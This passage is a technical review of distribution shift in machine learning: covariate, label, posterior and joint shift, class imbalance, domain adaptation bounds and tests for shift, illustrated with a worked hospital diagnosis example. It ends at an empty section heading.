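# Out-of-distribution generalisation beyond covariate shift: imbalanced classes, label shift and posterior shift

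## What can change between training and use

Out-of-distribution generalisation means predicting well on data from a different distribution than the one a statistical model was trained on. For instance, a hospital may fit a diagnostic model to its past patients, then use it on next year's patients or pass it to a hospital abroad. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that training cases and future cases are drawn independently from one distribution. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, note that if the two distributions may differ in any way at all, performance on new cases can be arbitrarily poor and learning from the training set is arguably pointless. Any guarantee about performance on new cases therefore requires an assumption about what stays the same between training and use.

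Theorists best understand covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved that maximum likelihood estimation on the training data matches the best possible method up to a constant factor, provided the model class contains the true relation and some regularity conditions hold. They left imbalanced data, posterior shift, and the removal of two of those conditions (identifiable parameters and a unique best fit) to future work. In AI safety, the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Learning Theory* lists a shift in the input distribution among the ways a model's alignment can break down.

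### Source, target and excess risk

X denotes the input, which is everything the model is given about a case, and Y denotes the label it has to predict. The source distribution, P_S, supplies the labelled training sample of n input-label pairs. The target distribution, P_T, is the distribution of cases in use, and only the model's errors on those cases count. The target data available to the analyst vary. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, studies the common case of an unlabelled target sample. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, assume a labelled target sample, usually much smaller than the source sample. Ge and colleagues use no target data.

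A loss function measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Ge and colleagues use another, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. A model's risk is its average loss over the whole distribution, and its excess risk is its risk on the target distribution minus the lowest risk attainable there. This minimum can be taken over all possible rules or only over models in the chosen class. The two minimums are equal when the class is well-specified, meaning that it contains the true probability of each label given each input.

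The rest of this section uses the following example. Of 1,000 patients in the source hospital, 100 have a certain disease. A scan shows a shadow in 90 of those 100 and in 180 of the 900 healthy patients. A third of the 270 patients with a shadow are therefore ill, compared with about 1.4% of the 730 without one. If all mistakes count equally, the best rule is to call everybody healthy, which is wrong 10% of the time. In a second hospital, half the patients are ill, but shadows are as common among the ill (90%) and among the healthy (20%) as in the first. Calling everybody healthy is wrong half the time there. Calling patients with a shadow ill and the others healthy misses 50 ill patients in 1,000 and wrongly calls 100 healthy patients ill, an error rate of 15%, and no rule based on the scan does better. The old rule therefore has an excess risk of 35 percentage points in the second hospital.

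Always answering "healthy" has zero excess risk in the first hospital and requires no data, so success on one problem doesn't show that a method is good. Theorists therefore fix a family of problems and consider the worst expected excess risk that a method has on any of them. The minimax rate is how fast the best possible method can reduce that worst case as the data grow. Establishing it takes two proofs, one that some method achieves the rate and one that no method can beat it. At a rate of 1/n, ten times the data cuts the bound on excess risk tenfold; at 1/√n, the same improvement takes a hundred times the data. The rate describes the hardest problems in the family, and a method may do much better on the problem at hand.

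### Two ways to split the joint distribution

The chance of seeing a given input together with a given label splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The left-hand split corresponds to drawing an input and then its label, and the right-hand split to drawing a class and then an input from that class. In the source hospital, the probability that a patient is ill and has a shadow is 0.27 × 1/3 = 0.09 using the first split and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 using the second. The types of shift differ in which factor stays the same between training and use.

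**Covariate shift** changes P(X) but keeps P(Y|X). A common example is a diagnostic model used on new patients. Suppose doctors start referring people because an earlier film showed a shadow, and the number of scans with a shadow rises from 270 to 540 in 1,000. A third of the patients with a shadow are ill, as before. But the overall share of patients who are ill rises from 10% to about 19%, and the share of ill patients with a shadow rises from 90% to about 97%. P(Y) and P(X|Y) have therefore both changed, although P(Y|X) has not.

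**Label shift** changes P(Y) but keeps P(X|Y), the class-conditional distribution. It also changes P(Y|X). At the hospital with the new prevalence, a patient with a shadow has an 82% chance of being ill (450 out of 550), against a third before. By Bayes' rule, each new probability is the old one multiplied by the ratio of the class's new share to its old share, then rescaled so that the results sum to one. Here the ratios are 5 for the ill and 5/9 for the healthy, which raises the probability of illness from a third to 82%.

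**Posterior shift** is a change in P(Y|X), which in its pure form leaves P(X) unchanged. This happens, for example, when a new diagnostic guideline counts a milder stage as disease. The same 270 patients in 1,000 show a shadow, but 180 of them now receive the diagnosis instead of 90. A change in class proportions alone could not explain this. If shadows were still as common within each class as before, 27% of patients would show one only if 10% were ill, which is the original share, so the number of diagnoses would not have changed either.

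In **joint shift**, both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) may change, as when a model is used in a country with older patients, more disease and different guidelines. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) judged the problem impossible to solve at the time when both factors of the joint distribution change, such as P(X) and P(Y|X). Later work has made progress by restricting how the factors may change together.

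Moving a model between hospitals tends to involve joint shift. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that a model from Duke University performed worse at other sites. In the Duke test set, 36 of 78 masses were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. Patients were also younger at Emory than at Duke and older in the third dataset, so correcting for prevalence alone would address only part of the change.

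The density ratio, a tool used throughout the field, is the probability density of a case under the target divided by its density under the source. Weighting each training example by this ratio makes the weighted average loss on source data an unbiased estimate of the target risk. The ratio generally depends on both input and label, but the same factors show when it simplifies. Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) cancels and leaves P_T(X)/P_S(X). Under label shift, P(X|Y) cancels and leaves P_T(Y)/P_S(Y), which is much easier to estimate than a function over images because it is only one number per class. The weights exist only if the source covers the target, since no finite weight can make up for a kind of case that never occurs in training.

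### Inputs that cause labels, and labels that cause inputs

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses the direction of cause and effect to identify which factor of the joint distribution is likely to stay fixed. It assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in the mix of causes gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change. If inputs cause labels, the mechanism is P(Y|X), and a new mix of inputs produces covariate shift. If labels cause inputs, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and a new mix of classes produces label shift. The paper's example of label causing input is a handwritten digit, where the intention to write a 7 causes the image. Diseases cause symptoms in the same way, which is why label shift is the usual model for a change in prevalence.

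The causal direction between image and label depends on where the labels come from, even for identical images. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label could have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change a biopsy result, because the cancer causes the mole's appearance, but it could change the label if a dermatologist marked the mole "suspicious" after looking at the photograph. The test is harder to apply to some labels, such as those from a radiologist's report, which may draw on blood results as well as the scan.

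Causal direction can suggest which probabilities will stay fixed, but how the sample was selected also matters. Suppose doctors send a mole for biopsy only if it looks suspicious. If that choice depends on the image alone, it leaves P(Y|X) unchanged and produces covariate shift, even though the label causes the input. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rule this out by definition, allowing covariate shift only where inputs cause labels. Tasche defines covariate shift and label shift by probabilities alone, which is all that the theorems require. Under these definitions, the two can both hold. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that this happens when the input determines the label with certainty, because a change in class proportions then leaves P(Y|X) unchanged.

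The causal question can also suggest that a shift has been misclassified. *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment* uses patchy patterns on chest X-rays as an example of concept drift, because doctors might have labelled them bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 afterwards. This looks more like a class whose share rose from zero, since a new disease had arrived and the criteria for bacterial pneumonia need not have changed. The redefinition of sepsis in 2016 is a clearer case of posterior shift, because the same patient could meet one definition and not the other. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* notes that this change fell in the middle of the database's records, which run from 2010 to 2018.

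### Names that clash

Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained that authors used different names for one concept and one name for different concepts. Authors still do this, and "label shift" is perhaps the worst case. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines it as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed. P(Y) can then change only if P(X) changes, so this definition describes covariate shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) fixes P(X) and lets P(Y) change, which forces P(Y|X) to change and so describes posterior shift. A reader who applies one source's correction for "label shift" under another source's definition will correct the wrong factor.

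"Conditional shift" also has two meanings. It means a change in P(Y|X) in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), but a change in P(X|Y) in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) extends "concept shift" to classes that never appeared in training. From here on, this report uses the names in the first column below.

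| Name | What stays the same | What changes | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Chance of each label given the input | Distribution of inputs | Population drift, population shift, feature shift |
| Label shift | Distribution of inputs within each class | Class proportions | Prior probability shift, prior shift, target shift, prevalence shift |
| Posterior shift | Distribution of inputs, in the pure form | Chance of each label given the input | Posterior drift, concept shift, concept drift, annotation shift |
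| Joint shift | Neither conditional distribution, in general | Possibly every factor | Often just "dataset shift" or "distribution shift" |

The "target" in "target shift" is the target variable, meaning the label, not the target distribution. "Prior" refers to the probability of a class before seeing the input, and "posterior" to its probability afterwards; neither is a Bayesian belief about parameters. "Drift" usually suggests change over time, but Cai and Wei also use "posterior drift" for the gap between labels from crowdworkers and labels from experts.

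### Class imbalance

Class imbalance means that some classes have far fewer training examples than others. It is a property of the training sample, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat it separately from dataset shift. If 10% of patients are ill both in training and in use, the classes are imbalanced but their proportions have not shifted. When all mistakes count equally, a rule that calls everybody healthy can have the lowest error rate, even though it is useless to a doctor.

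Class imbalance leads to a shift in two ways. The target proportions may differ, as in the second hospital, or the analyst may change the error measure, typically to the balanced error, which is the unweighted average of the error rates within each class. A rule that calls everybody healthy misclassifies 0% of the healthy and 100% of the ill, so its balanced error is 50%. A rule that goes by the shadow misclassifies 20% of the healthy and 10% of the ill, so its balanced error is 15%. These match the rules' ordinary errors in the hospital where half the patients are ill, because balanced error is ordinary error on a distribution with equal class proportions and unchanged P(X|Y). Training to minimise balanced error is therefore label shift with a known target distribution.

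Engineers often rebalance a training set so that every class is equally common, but Castro and colleagues warn that this itself creates a prevalence shift. A model trained on the rebalanced scans would estimate an 82% chance of disease for a patient with a shadow, but only a third of such patients in the source hospital have the disease.

### Two senses of "identifiable"

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if infinite samples from the observable distributions would determine it uniquely. Results on shift depend on whether each of two quantities is identifiable.

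Unlabelled data can sometimes identify the target distribution. Consider an analyst who knows the source distribution completely, has only unlabelled scans from the target, and assumes label shift. If shadows appear in 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and a share π of the new patients is ill, shadows must appear in a fraction 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) of the scans. If that fraction is 55%, only π = 1/2 fits, so the target distribution is identifiable. If shadows were equally common in both groups, every π would fit and it would not be identifiable. Under posterior shift, the scans look the same whether 90 or 180 of the patients with shadows have the diagnosis, so unlabelled scans cannot identify the target. More scans make an estimate less noisy, but identifying such a target requires another kind of data or a stronger assumption.

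The other quantity is the model's parameter. Ge and colleagues study phase retrieval, a model in which the label is the square of a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Reversing the sign of every weight leaves the predictions unchanged on any target, so the loss has no unique minimiser, but this does no harm. A different failure occurs when the data do not determine some direction of the parameter. Statisticians detect it with the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the data determine each direction and is singular when one direction is left free. For example, if two measurements always coincide in the source, a linear model can learn the sum of their coefficients but not how to divide it between them. Every division predicts equally well on the source, but the predictions differ on a target where the measurements no longer coincide.

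## Why unlabelled data cannot show which shift has occurred

Labels from the target often arrive long after the inputs. A hospital has a new patient's scan the same day but may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis. In the meantime, it can monitor the scans for changes. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) develops a method for this kind of monitoring and describes such a change as an early warning that can prompt retraining or human review. But the right correction depends on which factor of the joint distribution has changed, and the inputs alone cannot show which one it is.

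### Many targets fit the same inputs

The source is the second hospital from the earlier example, where half the patients are ill and 55% of scans show a shadow. Y = 1 means that a patient is ill and X = 1 means that the scan shows a shadow, with P(X=1|Y=1) = 0.9 and P(X=1|Y=0) = 0.2. The rule "predict Y = X" has an error rate of 15% in this hospital. In the target hospital, 76% of scans show a shadow, and no patient has a diagnosis yet. We assume both samples are large enough to treat these figures as exact.

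Under label shift, the new share of ill patients, π, must satisfy 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.76, which gives π = 0.8. The rule's error is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12.

Under covariate shift, the chances of illness are the same as in the source: 9/11 for patients with a shadow (0.45 out of 0.55) and 1/9 for patients without one (0.05 out of 0.45). The share of ill patients in the target is therefore 0.76 × 9/11 + 0.24 × 1/9, or about 0.648. The rule's error is 0.76 × 2/11 + 0.24 × 1/9, or about 0.165. So the same rise in shadows means the rule has become less accurate under covariate shift but more accurate under the other assumption.

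Many other targets also fit the unlabelled data. Let a be the chance that a target patient with a shadow is ill, and b the chance that one without a shadow is ill. Any values of a and b from 0 to 1 give a valid joint distribution in which 76% of scans show a shadow. The rule's error is 0.76(1 − a) + 0.24b, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

| Assumption about the target | a | b | Share of patients who are ill | Error of "predict Y = X" |
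|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 0.947 | 0.333 | 0.800 | 0.120 |
| Covariate shift | 0.818 | 0.111 | 0.648 | 0.165 |
| Unrestricted change in P(Y\|X), best case | 1 | 0 | 0.760 | 0 |
| Unrestricted change in P(Y\|X), worst case | 0 | 1 | 0.240 | 1 |

To prove this in general, let P_T(X) be the observed distribution of target inputs and Q(Y|X) be any conditional distribution of labels. The product P_T(X)Q(Y|X) is a valid joint distribution, and summing it over the labels gives back P_T(X). Without an assumption connecting the source and target distributions, the labelled source data do not constrain Q, so every Q fits the data. A given prediction rule can therefore have any target error rate from 0 to 1, because Q can make the label always agree with the prediction, always disagree, or agree with any probability in between.

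Unlabelled data can still rule out some explanations. Under label shift, the share of scans with a shadow has to lie between 20% and 90%, so a share of 95% would rule out label shift. Richer inputs give a stricter check, because their whole target distribution must be a mixture of the source's class-conditional distributions. Covariate shift requires only that the source cover P_T(X), so inputs that pass the check for label shift are always compatible with covariate shift too.

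### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that estimating a model's accuracy on the target distribution is in general no easier than identifying the whole distribution. If the classifier may be any function of the input, its target accuracy is identifiable only when the assumptions about the shift fix P_T(Y|X) uniquely. If two versions of P_T(Y|X) remain possible, a classifier that always picks a label more likely under the first version than under the second, wherever they differ, is more accurate under the first.

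No single method can estimate accuracy consistently (approaching the truth as the samples grow) under both covariate shift and label shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with different means. A change in the mixture of these distributions could come from either shift. The source errors must be weighted by P_T(X)/P_S(X) under covariate shift and by P_T(Y)/P_S(Y) under label shift, so a method that is correct for one shift gives the wrong estimate for the other.

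Their claim that the two answers differ for every classifier is slightly too strong. If the source classes are equally common, a cut-off midway between the two means has the same error under both shifts. Similarly, in the hospital example, if shadows appear in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, the rule errs 10% of the time under either shift. The impossibility result still holds, because a general method must also work for the classifiers where the answers differ.

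The same paper proposes a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the model's source error. The share of target cases below the same threshold is its estimate of the target error. Across a range of image and language benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This is good evidence about the shifts in those benchmarks, but the estimate depends only on the target inputs, so it would be the same for every row of the table above. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail on some shifts.

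### Why similar inputs are not enough

A natural hope is that a model will remain accurate if the target inputs resemble the source inputs. The best-known bound on target error shows what else this requires. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives it for any classifier h in a chosen class H:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + A + λ

The quantity A measures how far apart the source and target input distributions are. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves, and estimating it requires target labels.

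In the hospital example, let H contain the four possible rules for a yes-or-no input: follow the shadow, reverse it, call everybody ill, or call everybody healthy. For the rule that follows the shadow, the source error is 0.15 and A is 0.76 − 0.55 = 0.21, whatever happened to the labels. Under label shift, λ is 0.27, so the bound is 0.63, against a true error of 0.12. In the worst case in the table, λ is 0.74 and the bound is 1.10, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The two cases differ only in λ, which cannot be estimated from the available data. Later bounds have much the same difficulty. In the summary table of *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020), about two-thirds of the entries contain a term that cannot be estimated from the available data.

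*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that λ is still needed under covariate shift, even though the labelling rule stays fixed. In one of its examples, the input is a number between 0 and 1. Six source points and six target points alternate along the line, with every source point labelled 0 and every target point labelled 1. Because the points alternate, the probabilities that the two distributions give any interval differ by at most 1/6, and with a thousand points of each kind they would differ by at most 1/1,000. Covariate shift holds because no point has two different labels. But a threshold rule that is perfect on the source mislabels at least five of the six target points.

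From constructions like this Ben-David and colleagues derived two theorems about a learner that has labelled source data and unlabelled target data:

- Covariate shift and close input distributions do not together guarantee success. This holds for any class whose VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.
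- Covariate shift and the existence of a classifier in H that is accurate on both distributions do not guarantee success either. Here the class has to contain, on some part of the input space, more than two sets of positive inputs nested inside one another, as threshold rules do.

In both cases, for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a labelling function for which the learner's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. By the bound above, however, close input distributions and a single classifier that is accurate on both domains are sufficient together, and the covariate shift assumption is then unnecessary.

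They also showed that reweighting the source to resemble the target can greatly increase the error. Suppose source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The learner uses threshold rules that predict 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, which errs only on inputs above 0.9. Now suppose all target inputs lie above 0.9. Reweighting gives no weight to source inputs below 0.9, so the cut-off moves to 1. This reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the labels there are still 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they have changed to 0. The learner has the same labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs in both cases, so it cannot tell whether reweighting will help.

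These results rest on a different obstacle from the one in the hospital example. In the hospital example, the covariate shift assumption determined the target error exactly because the source contained many labelled patients with each kind of scan. In the alternating example, the source contains no labels at any target point, so the assumption gives no practical information about the target labels. Ben-David and colleagues argue that requiring the source to cover the target would not remove this obstacle, because adding the missing points to the source with tiny probability would meet the requirement without changing the outcome.

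Substantial overlap between source and target doesn't fully solve the problem either. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) assumes covariate shift, a source that gives every input at least half its target probability, and a known class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect classifier for the target. The number of samples required can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs, N, grows. The lower bound for the source and target samples combined is √((1 − 2(ε + δ))N), where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. For images of 100 black-or-white pixels, with ε and δ both 0.1, that is about 9 × 10¹⁴ samples, most of which can be unlabelled.

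Stronger assumptions about the labelling rule avoid this dependence. Ben-David describes one such assumption, that nearby inputs usually share a label and the boundaries between classes run through regions with few cases. Copying the label of the nearest source case then works under covariate shift, but when inputs have many dimensions, the error bound shrinks slowly as source cases are added. With ten dimensions, halving the part of the bound that depends on sample size takes 2,048 times as many source cases.

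Engineers often try to make the source and target similar by training a network whose internal representation of the inputs has the same distribution in both. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the representations match and the source error is small, but the target error is not. In a simpler example, X is a fair coin toss in both distributions, with Y = X in the source and Y = 1 − X in the target. The input distributions already match, but a classifier with no source errors is wrong on every target case.

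### What a few target labels reveal

A small number of labels can show which shift has occurred in the hospital example. Among patients without a shadow, a third are ill under label shift and a ninth under covariate shift. If doctors diagnose 30 such patients in the target, they should find about ten ill under label shift and three or four under covariate shift. Diagnosing some patients with a shadow as well would help detect changes that fit neither assumption.

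This works because the input has only two values, so many patients share each one. Detailed scans never repeat exactly. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) studies tests of whether P(Y|X) is the same in two labelled samples. Suppose a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm whenever the two conditional distributions are equal, however complicated they are. The paper proves that if the inputs are continuous, such a test also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real difference, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm 5% of the time.

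As with the alternating points, a label could depend on details of the input too fine for any sample to reveal, so one fixed P(Y|X) can generate data that look as if two hospitals followed different rules. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a similar theorem for tests of conditional independence and describes tests that do work when the conditioning variable is discrete.

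A useful test for a change in P(Y|X) needs an assumption about how P(Y|X) or the density ratio behaves, such as smoothness. Lee and colleagues offer two approaches. The first pools the two samples and tests whether the label is independent of the sample it came from, given the input. The second reweights one sample so that its input distribution matches the other's, then compares the joint distributions, which requires an accurate density ratio. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) develops another test and notes that bias becomes harder to control as the number of input variables grows. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) allows the labelled target sample to be much smaller than the training sample.

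A rejection may also have more than one explanation. *WATCH* (2025) monitors a model in use after weighting past cases to correct for an expected covariate shift. An alarm can mean that P(Y|X) has changed or that the weights are inaccurate.

Other research combines a few labels with many unlabelled cases. In *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026) fit a model to each small labelled batch and use it to predict labels for the unlabelled cases. They compare these predictions with those expected if nothing had changed, and express the evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against "no change". If the analyst rejects "no change" only once the wealth has grown twentyfold, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often the analyst checks. One application is evaluating language models, where human judgements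 are the scarce labels and a model's judgements are the easily obtained inputs. In their experiments, the unlabelled cases made the test more powerful even when the predictions were inaccurate.

This gain depends on knowing the type of shift in advance. The data alone can show only that the joint distribution has changed. The change must involve the class proportions if P(X|Y) is fixed, and P(Y|X) if P(X) is fixed. Tenzer and colleagues assume that one or the other is fixed, depending on the hypothesis. An analyst who wrongly assumed that P(X) was fixed could mistake a change in the mix of patients for a change in diagnosis.

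Checking whether the model still works does not require diagnosing the shift. Labelling 400 randomly chosen target patients would estimate the rule's error with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, whatever had changed. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) argues that any method that uses target labels to estimate the shift should be compared with such a direct audit. By its formula, about 4,200 labels are enough to bound how much worse each of ten candidate models is than the current one, to within five percentage points of the measured difference and with 95% confidence. Separate guarantees for each class require more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that the total number of labels needed grows slightly faster than the number of classes and quadruples when the permitted error is halved.

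### Which change caused the loss of accuracy

An audit shows that accuracy has fallen but not what to do about it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the change in a model's average loss into three parts. Their method compares P(Y|X) between source and target on a "shared" distribution of inputs, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. The calculation changes one thing at a time:

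1. It keeps the source's P(Y|X) and moves from the source inputs to the shared inputs. A large increase in loss means that the target has more of the cases that were already hard in the source.
2. It keeps the shared inputs and replaces the source's P(Y|X) with the target's. A large increase means that the relation between input and label has changed for the worse.
3. It keeps the target's P(Y|X) and moves from the shared inputs to the target inputs. A large increase means that the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training.

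The weights come from a second classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. The method needs labelled target cases, though possibly far fewer than training a new model would.

Cai and colleagues used 2018 census data to predict whether people had a job, deliberately leaving out education. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the decomposition attributed much of the drop to a change in P(Y|X). Marylanders tend to have more education, so people with the same recorded characteristics had a different chance of being employed there. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

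In another experiment, the researchers varied the ages in the training data. When the data included only people aged 25 or under, most of the loss came from the third part, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, the first part was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The decomposition pointed to a suitable remedy each time, although the researchers had built these shifts themselves and knew which one had occurred.

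Label shift also changes P(Y|X), so a large second part does not by itself show that the labelling rule has changed. In the hospital example, label shift lowers the error by 3.0 percentage points. The three parts are +0.9, −1.4 and −2.5, so the method attributes nearly half of the net change to P(Y|X), although only the class proportions changed. Cai and colleagues allow the analyst to decompose by label instead of by input. The second part is then zero, because the error within each class is still 10% for the ill and 20% for the healthy.

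The largest application of this method here is WhyShift, a benchmark that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built from five tabular datasets. Three came from the US census and the others covered traffic accidents and taxi journeys. They tested 22 learning methods in more than 86,000 configurations, mostly on shifts between places, such as training in California and testing in Puerto Rico. To find the cause of each loss, they decomposed the performance of the best configuration of one method, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Among 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points, changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over half the loss in 87% of cases. (The paper's introduction puts the share of pairs with mainly this cause at 80%.)

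The type of shift also affected how well source accuracy predicted target accuracy. In the five featured shifts between places, changes in P(Y|X) accounted for at least 60% of the loss, and a linear fit to the models' source and target accuracies explained only 4% to 51% of the variation in target accuracy. The fit explained 75% in a shift over time where P(Y|X) played a small part, and 84% in an artificial shift between age groups where it played none. Choosing the model with the best source accuracy is therefore much less reliable when P(Y|X) has changed.

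These results are strong evidence that covariate shift alone poorly describes many failures on tabular data. They are weaker evidence of how common each shift is, since the 169 pairs were ones where accuracy had fallen sharply. The count also mixes label shift with other changes in P(Y|X). Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not measure, that missing variables explain the pattern and that P(Y|X) changes less in images and text because the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

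The evidence on images is mixed and harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use from satellite photographs, trained on images from before 2013 (the source) and tested on images from 2016 onwards (the target). One used ordinary training, and the other also learned to make its representations of source and target images hard to tell apart. The second network lost less accuracy to changes in the distribution of representations but more to changes in the relation between representation and label, and overall it did no better on the target. The measured change in that relation depends on what each network extracts from a photograph, so it does not show that the labels of identical photographs changed.

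*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) addresses another weakness of such comparisons. The source's P(Y|X) is undefined where the source has no inputs, so it cannot be compared with the target's there. The method pairs source inputs with target inputs to keep the total distance between them small, then averages the difference in label distributions across the pairs. If there are limits on how fast the model and the loss can change, the target error is at most the source error plus weighted measures of covariate and concept shift.

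Chen and Xia's measure of concept shift can be positive when P(Y|X) has not changed. Under covariate shift in the hospital example, 21% of the pairs match a source patient without a shadow to a target patient with one. The chances of illness differ by about 0.71 within these pairs, so the measured concept shift is about 0.15. Noisy labels add a separate bias, because the estimator compares the labels of individual cases. Two samples from the same source hospital would give an estimate of about 0.25 instead of zero, since patients with the same scan can have different diagnoses. Chen and Xia prove that the bias from noisy labels disappears when the input determines the label, and they bound it otherwise.

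They tested the method on enzyme data and two sets of images. For the enzymes, they trained on 60 families and tested on 120 others, and attributed the poor predictions to large changes in P(Y|X). Given how the measure behaves in the hospital example, some of that apparent change may come from differences in the inputs or from noise. One image set contained handwritten digits whose colours change between domains, and the other contained objects drawn or photographed in different styles. The error bound rose and fell with the actual error in both image sets, although it was much looser for the objects. These experiments test the bound on chosen benchmarks and do not measure how often each factor changes, so the conjecture about images and text remains open.

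## Imbalanced classes: how the rarest class limits accuracy

Class imbalance is in one respect easier to handle than most shifts, because the analyst usually knows the target class proportions. The choice of error measure often fixes them, and correcting a model for known proportions takes one line of arithmetic. The harder problem is that the rare class has few training examples, and more examples of the common class often cannot make up for the shortage.

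### When imbalance needs a correction

When classes are imbalanced but the distribution doesn't shift between training and testing, and all mistakes count equally, rebalancing the training cases can increase the overall error rate. In the earlier hospital example, where 10% of patients are ill, classifying patients by the shadow on the scan gives the lowest balanced error but misclassifies 19% of them, while calling everybody healthy misclassifies only 10%.

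Unequal losses turn imbalance into a label shift, just as choosing the balanced error does. Suppose a missed illness has loss c₁, a false alarm has loss c₀, and a share π of patients is ill. The average loss is c₁π times the error rate among the ill plus c₀(1 − π) times the error rate among the healthy. This is proportional to the plain error in a population where the share of ill patients is c₁π / (c₁π + c₀(1 − π)). If 1% of patients are ill and a missed illness is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that share is one half, and the average loss is proportional to the balanced error.

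A model that rarely predicts the rare class may therefore have learned its task perfectly. Xia and Klusowski (2026) illustrate this in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* with two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread. If the means are two standard deviations apart and 1% of cases are positive, their formula implies that the rule that minimises plain error misses 90% of the positives, even when both distributions are known exactly. The rule that minimises balanced error misses only 16% of the positives, but it also misclassifies 16% of the negatives.

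### Correcting a predicted probability

The earlier correction for label shift, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one and then rescales, is simplest in terms of odds. Let p be the predicted probability of the positive class when its share is π, and p′ the probability when its share is π′. Dividing the corrected probability of one class by that of the other cancels the rescaling and gives

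p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

With 1% positives in training and equal classes in the target, the correction multiplies the odds by 99. A predicted probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.25, which become 24.75, so the corrected probability is about 0.96. A corrected probability of 0.5 corresponds to a source probability of 0.01 (odds of 1 to 99), so the decision threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.01. In general, the best threshold for balanced error is the positive class's share of the training distribution. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025) also note this in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*.

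The correction requires no retraining, so one model can serve several targets if their class proportions are known. But the correction can greatly magnify errors in small probabilities. If a patient's true probability of illness is 0.005 in the source population, it becomes 0.33 under equal classes, and the right prediction is "healthy". A model that estimates 0.02 instead gets a corrected value of 0.67 and predicts "ill".

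Xia and Klusowski proved that the root-mean-square error of the corrected probabilities on the target is at most √((1 − π)/2)/π times that of the original probabilities on the source. For π = 0.01, this factor is about 70. But the bound can be loose. In logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, the correction adds ln 99 (about 4.6) to the log-odds, so an error in the log-odds stays the same size.

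### What a hundred positives can measure

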